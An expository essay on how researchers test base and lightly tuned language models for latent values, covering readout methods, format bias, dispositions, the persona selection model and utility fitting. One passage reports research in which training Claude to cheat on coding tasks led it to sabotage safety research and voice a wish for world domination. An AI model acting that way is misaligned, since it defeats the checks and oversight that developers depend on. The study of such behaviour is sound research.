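# Eliciting latent values from base and lightly tuned language models

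## Base models, light tuning and the ways of testing for values

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Light tuning is a small amount of further training, such as training on a few hundred examples or changing only a small share of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers test base and lightly tuned models for latent values, which are stable leanings toward some outcomes or judgments that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Developers build chatbots from base models, so a leaning present at this stage may remain in the finished chatbot.

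The results of such tests are easy to misread. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used a political questionnaire that Swiss members of parliament had filled in as candidates. They gave language models one politician's answers to a long series of questions and had them predict that politician's answer to one more. An early OLMo base model from the Allen Institute for AI predicted "no" every time, whether the question concerned free markets, redistribution or crime, and regardless of which politician's answers came before it.

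These answers could equally express political opposition to everything or come from a habit of producing the word "no" after a long list of short answers. If they come from habit, the test hasn't measured the model's politics, and the model may still have leanings that a different test would bring out. Telling which explanation is right takes more than the answers themselves. It also takes some knowledge of how developers train these models, what a model does with a prompt, and how experimenters turn its output into an answer.

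### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining uses most of the computing power. Developers train a network from scratch to predict the next token, a chunk of text such as a word or part of one, across an enormous collection of web pages, code and scientific papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, successors of the model that always predicted "no".

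Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, 100 billion tokens in the case of Olmo 3. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the practice, describes three things that developers change at this stage: the quality of the data, the schedule for the size of each training step, and the length of text the model can handle. The term is new and has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition, which lists instruction-formatted data among the usual ingredients.

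Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant responds well to a user. The model still predicts tokens, but they now come mostly from an assistant's replies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 2.15 million conversations for this step, 150,000 of them about safety.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 pairs. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

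Light tuning usually uses one of these last methods at a scale several thousand times smaller. A few hundred examples are meant to teach the model to answer in a form that a tester can score, without teaching it what to answer. The tuning should elicit leanings the model already has without instilling new ones, but it isn't obvious that small training sets achieve this.

### What a base model does with a question

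A base model continues documents. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, a probability of coming next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, gives the example of "The study found that". A model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the document and runs the model again. Setting the temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, while setting it above 1 gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being drawn.

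When a base model is given only the question "Should the retirement age rise?", an answer is just one plausible continuation. The question could also be a headline followed by an article, or an item in a list of essay topics followed by another topic. If an answer does follow, it belongs to whatever persona the model is predicting, meaning the character whose words these would be. Assistant training largely ensures that a chatbot replies, and that it replies as the assistant. A person testing a base model has to use the prompt to establish that an answer comes next and who is giving it.

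Without help such as answered examples in the prompt, a base model may not give a usable answer at all. When Haller and colleagues also questioned base models without answered examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and academic partners, describes two small models, one trained only on Wikipedia articles and the other only on educational PDF documents. Neither produced valid answers to multiple-choice questions. After a short round of further training on conversations and exam questions, both models could be scored, but they were only guessing on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question (24.0% and 25.6% correct). The extra training had therefore taught them to answer in the right format but very little else. A values test run before that training would have recorded no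 leaning because the models couldn't produce valid answers, regardless of any values they had.

Few-shot prompting is the usual remedy. The tester puts several solved examples before the real question, so that the most plausible continuation is another answer of the same kind. This doesn't change the model's parameters. The questionnaire in the Swiss experiment is a long few-shot prompt, and it did concentrate the models' predictions on "yes" and "no". But examples can influence the content of the answer as well as its form. Haller and colleagues tried to cancel out this influence by repeating each question with many different politicians' answers and averaging the results.

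A chat template is another aid, but a risky one with base models. It is a fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, usually with special tokens that don't appear in ordinary text. Chatbots learn this layout in fine-tuning, but a base model may never have seen it. When Ettinger and colleagues tried midtraining on conversations that included the special tokens, the model kept producing those tokens in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When they used ordinary text instead of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. They attribute the drop to 0 mainly to the scoring program, which could no longer find the answers in the output. Any value test that relies on a similar program can fail in the same way.

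### Four ways to read an answer

Even with a good prompt, the tester has to choose a readout, the method of getting an answer from the model. To see why this choice matters, suppose someone wants to know whether a base model leans toward honesty or tact when a friend gives a disappointing present. The figures in this example are invented.

With option probabilities, the tester lists two options, A for telling the truth and B for pretending to like the present, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Say A gets 0.12 and B gets 0.06. The usual step is to divide by the total for the valid answers:

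0.12 / (0.12 + 0.06) = 0.67 for honesty.

Haller and colleagues do the same with "yes" and "no". The 0.67 is weaker evidence of a leaning than it looks, because it rests on only 18% of the model's probability; the other 82% went to tokens that are not answers. The model may also give A more probability because of the letter itself or because that option comes first. Tice and colleagues guard against this by averaging over eight versions of each prompt (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

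Sentence probabilities do without letters. The tester writes "When a friend gives you a present you dislike, you should" and compares two endings, "tell the truth" and "pretend to like it". The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. If every word is one token, the calculation might run:

- "tell the truth": 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.090
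- "pretend to like it": 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.065

The honesty ending has the higher total probability. But longer endings tend to score lower on this measure, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one. If the tester corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, honesty gets 0.45 and tact gets 0.50, so tact scores higher. Both calculations are defensible, which is a reason to choose one before seeing the results.

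For a free-text readout, the tester lets the model write freely. Out of 100 continuations, perhaps 35 recommend the truth, 25 recommend tact, and 40 drift into a story or an advertisement. A person or another model has to sort them, which introduces errors. Among the 60 that take a side, 58% favour honesty. This readout is the closest to how people use language models, and its results may differ from those of other readouts. Haller and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that open-ended answers can differ strongly from forced yes-or-no ones.

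The last readout uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction, instead of its output. The tester collects activations for prompts that call for candour and for prompts that call for tact, then subtracts one group's average from the other's to get a direction in the space of activations. The tester can check whether the activations for the question about the present lie toward the candour end or the tact end of this direction, or add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether the advice changes.

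*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) applies this method to a writing style, explaining things by analogy. Xu compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found a direction for analogy in every base model. In three of them, Google's Gemma-2 models, adding the direction did almost nothing useful. Their best combined scores for analogy quality, fluency and relevance were between 1.36 and 1.88 on a five-point scale, against 3.52 to 3.90 for the tuned versions. A direction can therefore exist in a model without steering what it writes. Finding a direction is also weak evidence by itself, since subtracting one average from another nearly always yields one. The low scores are again partly a matter of form, because the Gemma-2 base models hardly follow instructions, and Xu grants that this can't be fully separated from a failure specific to analogies.

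### Why "base" is now a matter of degree

Recent base models are trained on more than text that people wrote for other people. Olmo 3 Base is the best-documented case because its developers released the training data. According to their table, about 28 of the 100 billion tokens in the midtraining mix are synthetic question-and-answer data (13.9 billion), instruction data (6.1 billion) and step-by-step reasoning traces (8.3 billion). The largest question set consists of Reddit threads that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions. Tülu 3, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning, supplies 1.1 billion tokens, with blank lines in place of the special tokens. Chatbots wrote many of the reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues had good reason to include the instruction data and reasoning traces, since a mix with them beat one without them on every measure of base-model ability.

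Other developers put such material into pretraining itself. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, some of it web pages turned into question-and-answer pairs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, reports roughly 10 trillion for its own models. That includes 32.2 million documents made from chat conversations, in which an OpenAI model generated most of the replies. The team rendered them as plain text in many layouts, some with labels such as "User" and "Assistant", others as interviews or screenplays. Some of the conversations cover safety, which is probably the most important detail for a test of values, because a model trained on them has seen how an assistant responds to safety questions before anyone has fine-tuned it. The K2 team says its midtraining checkpoints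 are not directly comparable to outside models, because they have an advantage over base models and a disadvantage against fully trained assistants.

The models in *It's All Training* are base models by the usual definition, because they learn from a single synthetic collection with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. But a fifth of the queries in the main part of that collection call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

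Xu's results suggest that these differences affect what a tester can see. According to Xu, Gemma-2's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, while Qwen-2.5's developers included it. Adding the analogy direction worked far better in the Qwen base models, with scores of 2.57 to 3.05, than in the Gemma base models, and a Llama-3.1 base model fell in between at 2.35. Xu concludes that the amount of instruction data a model has been trained on matters more than whether it is labelled "base" or "instruct". That is plausible, but the three model families differ in many other ways and analogy is only one trait.

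Exposure to questions and conversations makes a base model easier to test, but it also makes the source of any leaning harder to identify, because the leaning might come from human authors or from an earlier chatbot. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that their models would know the format. Open releases help somewhat with identifying the source. Olmo 3's developers published its checkpoints, so a tester can compare the model before and after midtraining. The comparison is less clean for K2-Horizon because its pretraining data includes chat conversations.

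Any such result, including the unbroken run of "no", therefore raises three questions. Does the model have the value at all? Would a different prompt or readout have shown something else? And if the test finds no leaning (a null result), is that because the model has none or because this test could not have detected one?

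## What it means for a model to have a latent value

Whether a model has a value depends partly on what "has" means. For example, in a story Anthropic published as a sample of what a base model writes, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends the story with David putting his own ambitions first and writing a lukewarm reference that leaves Linda little chance.

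Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the model favours betraying colleagues, any more than a crime novelist favours murder. It is harder to say what further evidence would justify that conclusion, because researchers mean at least four things by a model's values:

- A disposition to choose: under stated conditions, the model would pick one kind of option over another.
- A tilt: across all the characters and answers the model might produce, some leanings get more probability than others.
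- A coherent preference ordering: the model's choices between outcomes are consistent enough for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, to predict them.
- A steering representation: something in the model's activations stands for the value and changes what the model writes.

A model can have a value in one of these senses and lack it in another. All four senses also differ from knowledge of what people value, which is simpler.

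### Knowing a value and having it

To end the story as it did, the model must have learned a good deal about people, including that a colleague who asks for a reference expects an honest one, that ambition conflicts with loyalty, and that readers will take faint praise as a betrayal. This knowledge would be just as useful for writing a David who admits that he wants the job too and wishes Linda luck.

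When a model knows about people's values, its answers change to match whoever the prompt describes. A model that predicts the answers of left-wing and right-wing Swiss politicians equally well knows a lot about Swiss politics, but its accuracy is not evidence of its own leanings. If the model has a value of its own, that value should have some effect on its answers when the prompt describes nobody in particular.

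Any text implies some kind of writer, so it is hard to test a base model's values separately from its predictions about what writers say. Suppose the prompt is "Betraying a colleague is" and the model gives "wrong" a high probability. This may only reflect what most writers would put there. A tester could compare the result with the model's response to "Most people think that betraying a colleague is", which explicitly asks for the common opinion. Knowledge of majority opinion wouldn't explain a difference between the two, although knowledge of what a narrower group of writers tends to say still could.

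### The glass in its packing

It is natural to think of a latent value as a disposition, because a disposition can exist without ever showing. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. Such a glass is fragile even if nobody ever touches it. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

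The analysis fails if the glass is wrapped in packing material, because the glass still seems fragile even though a blow no longer breaks it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Stray special tokens probably masked the mathematical ability of the Olmo 3 model that scored 0 on school mathematics, and a formatting error like this could also mask a value.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on this philosophical literature to say that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They count only the core function that scores each possible next token as the model. They treat the sampling method, the temperature and any hidden prompt or content filter as background conditions, like the packing. If values work the same way, a long run of short answers is packing too, and the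 early OLMo model's unbroken "no" could come from that run.

They add that a test has to match what the tester cares about. In their example, testers want to know whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If they show him only Yuan vases, his score is evidence about his skill with Ming vases only as far as the two kinds are alike. David's story has the same weakness, because how a model resolves a plot may be weak evidence of the advice it would give a real person in David's position.

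Ideas about hidden capabilities apply less well to values than they seem to. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. If a model gets hundreds of sums right under one good prompt, that is strong evidence that it can add, because it wouldn't get that many right by accident. But if one good prompt leads a model to write hundreds of betrayals, that shows only that it can write them, not that it favors betrayal.

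The comparison with a fragile glass fails because a base model can voice almost any character, so for almost any value there is a prompt under which the model would express it. If that were enough for having a value, as the simplest analysis implies, the model would be both loyal and treacherous. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a person who hates styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart on hearing the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. In roughly the same way, a prompt that begins "You are a ruthless careerist" can make a model express ruthlessness without showing that the model values it. A tester can remove the packing from a glass before testing it, but can't remove the prompt's influence from a model, because every prompt favours some characters over others.

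One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Manley and Wasserman, is to count an object as disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. For David, a tester would write many versions of the request, changing the names, the job and the genre while leaving David's character open. Betrayal in most versions would be evidence of a disposition to write betrayal when a rival asks for a reference, while a result that reversed whenever the names changed would be evidence against it. Critics of the "suitable proportion" object that nobody knows how to count or weight all the possible ways of striking a glass. The problem is worse with prompts, because the tester invents the cases and can bias the proportion without noticing.

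Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simplest analysis, say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. It is good practice to specify the conditions in the same way when describing a language model's values. Another tester can check a claim about the values a model shows in English short stories sampled at temperature 1, but a claim about what the model values in general doesn't specify what to test.

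Tuned models add a complication, because whatever training adds to mask a value is part of the model itself. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and an internal property that would remove this microstructure the moment anything struck it. Choi says the object isn't fragile, and several other philosophers disagree. The same dispute arises over whether a chatbot still has a leaning of its base model when training stops it from expressing that leaning. Training may also have removed the leaning altogether. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) points out that dispositions come and go, as when glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Light tuning could reveal a value or mask it, but like annealing, it could also change the value itself.

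### Do the characters' values cancel out?

People usually argue that base models have no values of their own because a base model can voice many characters with conflicting values, so none of those values belongs to the model. This argument builds on earlier descriptions of language models. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text. That same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described the models as simulators, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing.

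The premise that base models predict many characters is true, but less so than when the argument was published. Pretraining data now includes text in a chatbot's voice, and that one character may make up a growing share of what base models predict. The premise that these characters conflict holds for the retirement age and most of what divides political parties, but fails for a great many other judgments. For example, nearly every character a model might write would rather keep their fingers than lose them. Where the characters agree, the argument gives no reason to deny a common leaning.

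Even with both premises granted, the conclusion doesn't follow. Voters disagree with one another, and an electorate can still lean left or right. In the same way, the probability that David betrays Linda is a weighted average over the characters David might turn out to be:

P(betrayal) = Σ P(character) × P(betrayal given that character)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the opening leaves David loyal with probability 0.6, ambitious with 0.3 and timid with 0.1, and that these characters betray Linda with probabilities 0.05, 0.7 and 0.4. The total probability of betrayal is 0.03 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.28, a tilt toward loyalty. A second model might have the same knowledge of how each character behaves, and so the same three betrayal probabilities, but make David loyal with probability 0.3, ambitious with 0.6 and timid with 0.1. Its total is 0.475. The two models differ only in the probability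 they assign to each character, so the formula separates a tilt from knowledge of characters fairly cleanly.

A tendency would be good evidence for a value in this sense if it persisted across many openings and kinds of document, rather than changing with the genre. Stories need conflict, so a model might produce betrayals in fiction but recommend honesty in advice columns. A tester who sampled only fiction would be measuring a convention of fiction.

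Someone who thinks base models have no values can accept all this and still object that a tilt isn't a value, just as a library with more crime novels than romances isn't in favour of crime. The disagreement is about whether a value needs an owner who pursues it, and measuring tilts won't settle that. The tilt still matters for predicting behaviour, because developers make their assistants out of this cast of characters. A model's alignment prior is its distribution over aligned and misaligned actions when the character is an AI assistant.

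### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, describes how developers get one assistant from a model that can play many characters. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and robots that appear in text. This gives it a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of a character labelled "Assistant". Later training on prompts and replies provides evidence about that character. Each example raises the weight of the personas that would have given its reply to its prompt and lowers the weight of the others. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, still covers a range of possible Assistants, and the text of a conversation can narrow it further.

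By Bayes' rule, a persona's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability that it would give the reply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Assistant is conscientious with probability 0.90, careless with 0.08 and malicious with 0.02, and that these characters would cheat on a coding task with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.009, 0.016 and 0.010, which sum to 0.035. After one example of cheating, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 2% to 0.010 / 0.035, or about 29%.

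This would explain an odd result from Anthropic. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since all three characters might cheat when asked, which makes the example weak evidence of which one is speaking. Training adjusts parameters and doesn't literally compute posteriors, and Anthropic's researchers think treating all fine-tuning as this kind of updating goes somewhat too far.

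On this account, David has goals and values in the way Hamlet does, and whether the system that writes David has them is a separate question. Anthropic leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme, the network is itself an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it is a neutral simulator that runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and only the characters have goals. Testing characters could miss the values that matter most if there is an agent behind the persona, but a neutral simulator would have no values of its own to find. The debate is mostly about chatbots, and Anthropic's researchers set aside the more extreme idea that a base model is already an agent.

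One experiment compares a chatbot with its base model. In the text, a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will work out a dice probability, a task the chatbot likes. If it lands tails, Claude will write a program for poisoning a city's water, which the chatbot dislikes. The user's message breaks off at "it came up", and the model supplies the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned a probability of 88% to "heads" and 1% to "tails". Across 50 variants of the text, the chatbot consistently favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

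The unfinished sentence is the user's, so the chatbot's leaning has spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. This is consistent with an agent behind the persona, but also with a simulator in which the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. The base model's even split gives only limited support to the view that base models have no values of their own, because the researchers chose the tasks based on the chatbot's preferences. The base model evidently lacked Claude's preferences in this setting, but it may have had others that nobody tested.

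### Preferences that a utility function fits

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that language models do have values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and had models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". Each pair got 20 answers, ten in each order. To these choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ² and predicts that

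P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.2 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should choose the better one about 79% of the time.

The test is whether the fitted numbers predict choices left out of the fitting. They predicted 92.0% of these choices for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit improved with a model's general ability, and the largest models had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) less than 1% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, although chatbots deny such rankings when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

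They don't appear to have tested any base models. For most of their experiments, they used five commercial chatbots and a set of downloadable models, all of them chat or instruction-tuned versions. They suggest that large models rank things similarly because they share pretraining data. That may be true, but assistant training could also explain the similarity, since all of these models had been through it. Only a comparison with base models could separate the two explanations.

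A good fit is also weaker evidence of values than it may seem. A model that can accurately compare city populations would consistently pick the larger of two cities when asked, and a utility function would fit those choices well even though they reflect knowledge rather than values. The fit also doesn't show whose preferences the function describes. Mazeika and colleagues told a Llama chatbot that it was various American politicians and got a different preference ranking for each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The same parameters produced many rankings, as we would expect if a ranking belongs to a persona.

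The forced choice raises a further doubt, because *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the high-level findings didn't replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues partly allow for indifference by averaging the results from both orders of the options. A model with no preference often answers "A" in both orders, so averaging gives an even split, which improved the fit. But a model might pick the same outcome every time when forced to choose and still choose "neither" if it could. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a tester can't tell which good things matter more to a model unless they conflict, but forcing the conflict into two options makes the answers very sensitive to framing.

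The most damaging criticism is that these preferences may not affect how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven instruction-tuned models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not significantly different from chance.

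The null result is informative because Zhou and Ackerman checked that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice. When the models were simply told to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that an outcome motivates a model, but their data suggest a narrower reading. In three of the four sets of outcomes, every option was a number of lives saved, so even the low-ranked prize was a good one. When they attached a harmful cause to winning, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. So some outcomes do affect how well these models work, but how a model ranks the acceptable ones apparently doesn't.

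David's single story can't show whether the model has a value in this sense. A tester would need a prompt that gets a base model to answer "A" or "B" at all, and hundreds of comparisons between outcomes, some of them betrayals. If the answers formed a consistent order with betrayals ranked high, the tester would still have to show that the order stayed the same when the persona changed.

### Representations that steer

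The remaining definition places the value inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with one billion parameters and almost as well as the fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. The larger model's activations therefore contain the information, but the model might not use it when it chooses, just as Xu's analogy directions barely steered some base models.

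Steering is better evidence, but the model's knowledge confounds it too. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it processes a story about a character who faces one. The model evidently uses the same representation to describe a conflict and to respond to one. The researchers could also make the assistant secretive or sarcastic by adding the patterns for those traits to its activations. A base model that writes about David must represent betrayal somehow, so finding that representation doesn't show whether the model leans toward betrayal.

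Suppose a tester adds a "betrayal" direction while the base model writes, and David now ruins Linda's chances in nearly every version. The direction might favour disloyal choices, or it might just make betrayal the topic, as asking for a story about betrayal would. The tester could distinguish these by looking at other kinds of text. A topic direction should also produce more sermons against betrayal and more characters who resist the temptation. A direction that works as a value should change what characters choose and what advice columnists recommend, without making anyone talk about betrayal more.

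## Survey answers: format bias and consistency

Many researchers study a model's values by giving it a survey written for people, because the questions already exist and the model's answers can be compared with those of thousands of respondents. But these surveys are designed for respondents who read the options before choosing one, and a language model may favour an option because of its letter, position or wording. This is called format bias, and it can easily outweigh the effect of the question itself.

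### A census for language models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey to 43 language models. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year to collect data on topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included base models such as GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-3, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as well as tuned models.

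None of these questions is about values, but they are useful because the answers of about 3.2 million Americans are available for comparison, and because other researchers had used the same method to find out which people's opinions a model reflects. Each prompt contained one question with lettered options, and the readout was the probability the model assigned to each option.

They first kept the options in the census order and measured how evenly each model spread its probability across them. They used normalised entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. The entropy of Americans' answers varies greatly between questions. The question about sex splits people almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. For the base models, entropy was similar whatever the question.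 It differed mainly between models, with larger ones spreading their probability more evenly.

To find out what influenced the models' answers, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For each question, they measured the effect of the label with A-bias, which is the average probability of choosing the option labelled A under random ordering, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. They measured the remaining effect of the content with the adjusted response, which is the average probability of each answer, such as "agree", over all the orderings.

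Two invented models show the difference. Each answers a question with the options "agree" and "disagree", once in each order.

| | "Agree" when it is option A | "Agree" when it is option B | Adjusted response for "agree" | A-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When "agree" is option B, Model 1 chooses it with probability 0.2 and chooses "disagree", option A, with probability 0.8. It therefore chooses A with probability 0.8 in both orders, 0.3 above an even split. Model 2 chooses A with probability 0.9 when A is "agree" and 0.7 when A is "disagree", which also averages 0.8. The two models have the same bias toward A, but only Model 2 leans toward agreeing. A tester who used only the order with "agree" as option A would have reported strong agreement from both.

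All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to answer A almost regardless of the question. Tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models. Once the researchers averaged over the orderings, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question and at every size. The differences between base models came almost entirely from their format biases.

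The letter itself explains part of the effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models favoured "I" instead. Labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the label bias somewhat, but the models' answers then depended more on the options' position. No set of labels seems to be neutral, so testers need to average over orderings.

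These results undermine popular claims about whose values a model has. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found base models closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same opinion polls and found that these groups' answers were the nearest to an even split within income, ideology and religion, so a model that answers at random would also look most like them. The same pattern appeared in about 2,300 questions from international surveys of attitudes and values, so it isn't limited to questions about health insurance.

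Tuned models' adjusted answers varied more with the question, but this didn't generally bring them closer to the US population. Even the answers from GPT-4, the model most similar to the census, were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The base models may still have had small leanings. Entropy hardly changes near an even split (it is 0.97 for 60/40 and 0.99 for 55/45), so an entropy "close to 1" doesn't rule them out. If these small leanings all pointed the same way, they would add up to an overall tilt.

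A strong A-bias can also make the adjusted response understate a model's leaning. Suppose a model would choose "agree" with probability 0.62 if labels had no effect. With a strong enough A-bias, that probability might be 0.99 when "agree" is option A and 0.03 when it is option B, assuming that the effects of label and content add on the log-odds scale. The adjusted response is then 0.51, so most of the leaning has disappeared. Shuffling removes the bias on average, but it can't restore the lost information. This problem is most likely to have occurred in the smallest models, which had the strongest A-bias.

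A model the size of GPT-3 has almost certainly learned that most people did not have a baby last year, yet it gave a nearly even answer to the question about giving birth. This makes the flatness easy to recognise as a fault of the readout.

### Measuring consistency

Instead of asking which way a model leans, a tester can ask whether it gives the same answer twice. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, take consistency to be a necessary condition for having a value. They define value consistency as the similarity of a model's answers across four kinds of change:

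- paraphrases of one question
- different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal
- use-cases, meaning a multiple-choice answer and an open-ended one to the same question
- translations of one question into English, Chinese, German and Japanese

GPT-4 wrote most of their material, which comes to about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Each answer counts as supporting or opposing the topic. To compare answers, Moore and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

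JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum over the options of P × log(P/M). With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and is 0 for identical answers and 1 for two answers that each put all their probability on a different option. When there are more than two answers, the researchers find the distribution closest to all of them and average their distances from it.

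Base models were more consistent than their tuned versions, especially across questions on the same topic. On controversial American topics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had a mean inconsistency of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the tuned version, which is the basis for the finding that the base model is about 60% more consistent by topic. The highest possible score was about 0.46. The base model's scores also varied less across topics, from 0.07 to 0.20, while the tuned model's ranged from 0 (perfect consistency) on women's rights to 0.45, close to the maximum, on euthanasia.

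Human participants averaged 0.29, so they appeared less consistent than both models. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency, because people could answer only yes or no. Any change of mind counted as a complete reversal, whereas a model could shift its probabilities slightly.

### How an even split passes for consistency

A model that splits its answers evenly on every question would be perfectly consistent on this measure. The census study found nearly even splits in base models, which could explain their good scores.

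Moore and colleagues don't rule it out. They checked that the answer letters had a real share of the probability, shuffled the options, gave the base models a solved example, and left out models that couldn't handle multiple-choice questions. These precautions are sensible, but a model with no opinion on euthanasia could satisfy all of them. They also chose their measure partly because it gives little weight to uncertain reversals. They considered a measure based only on each question's most likely answer, but objected that it treats a conflict between two uncertain answers the same as a conflict between two certain ones.

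Jensen-Shannon divergence is a sensible measure of how much the probabilities move, but a poor way to tell whether a model keeps to one side. When the probabilities for two opposing options are swapped, the divergence in bits is 1 minus the entropy of either answer. Going from 55/45 in favour of euthanasia to 55/45 against it reverses the answer, with a divergence of about 0.007 bits. Going from 90/10 in favour to 90/10 against also reverses it, but the divergence is about 0.53 bits, more than 70 times as large.

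The published scores use a different scale. Their maximums, 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three, match the square root of the divergence computed with natural logarithms. On that scale, the two reversals would score about 0.04 and 0.32. A model whose support alternated between 67% and 33% would score about 0.12, the same as the Llama 3 base model's average. That average is therefore compatible with a model that changes sides from question to question.

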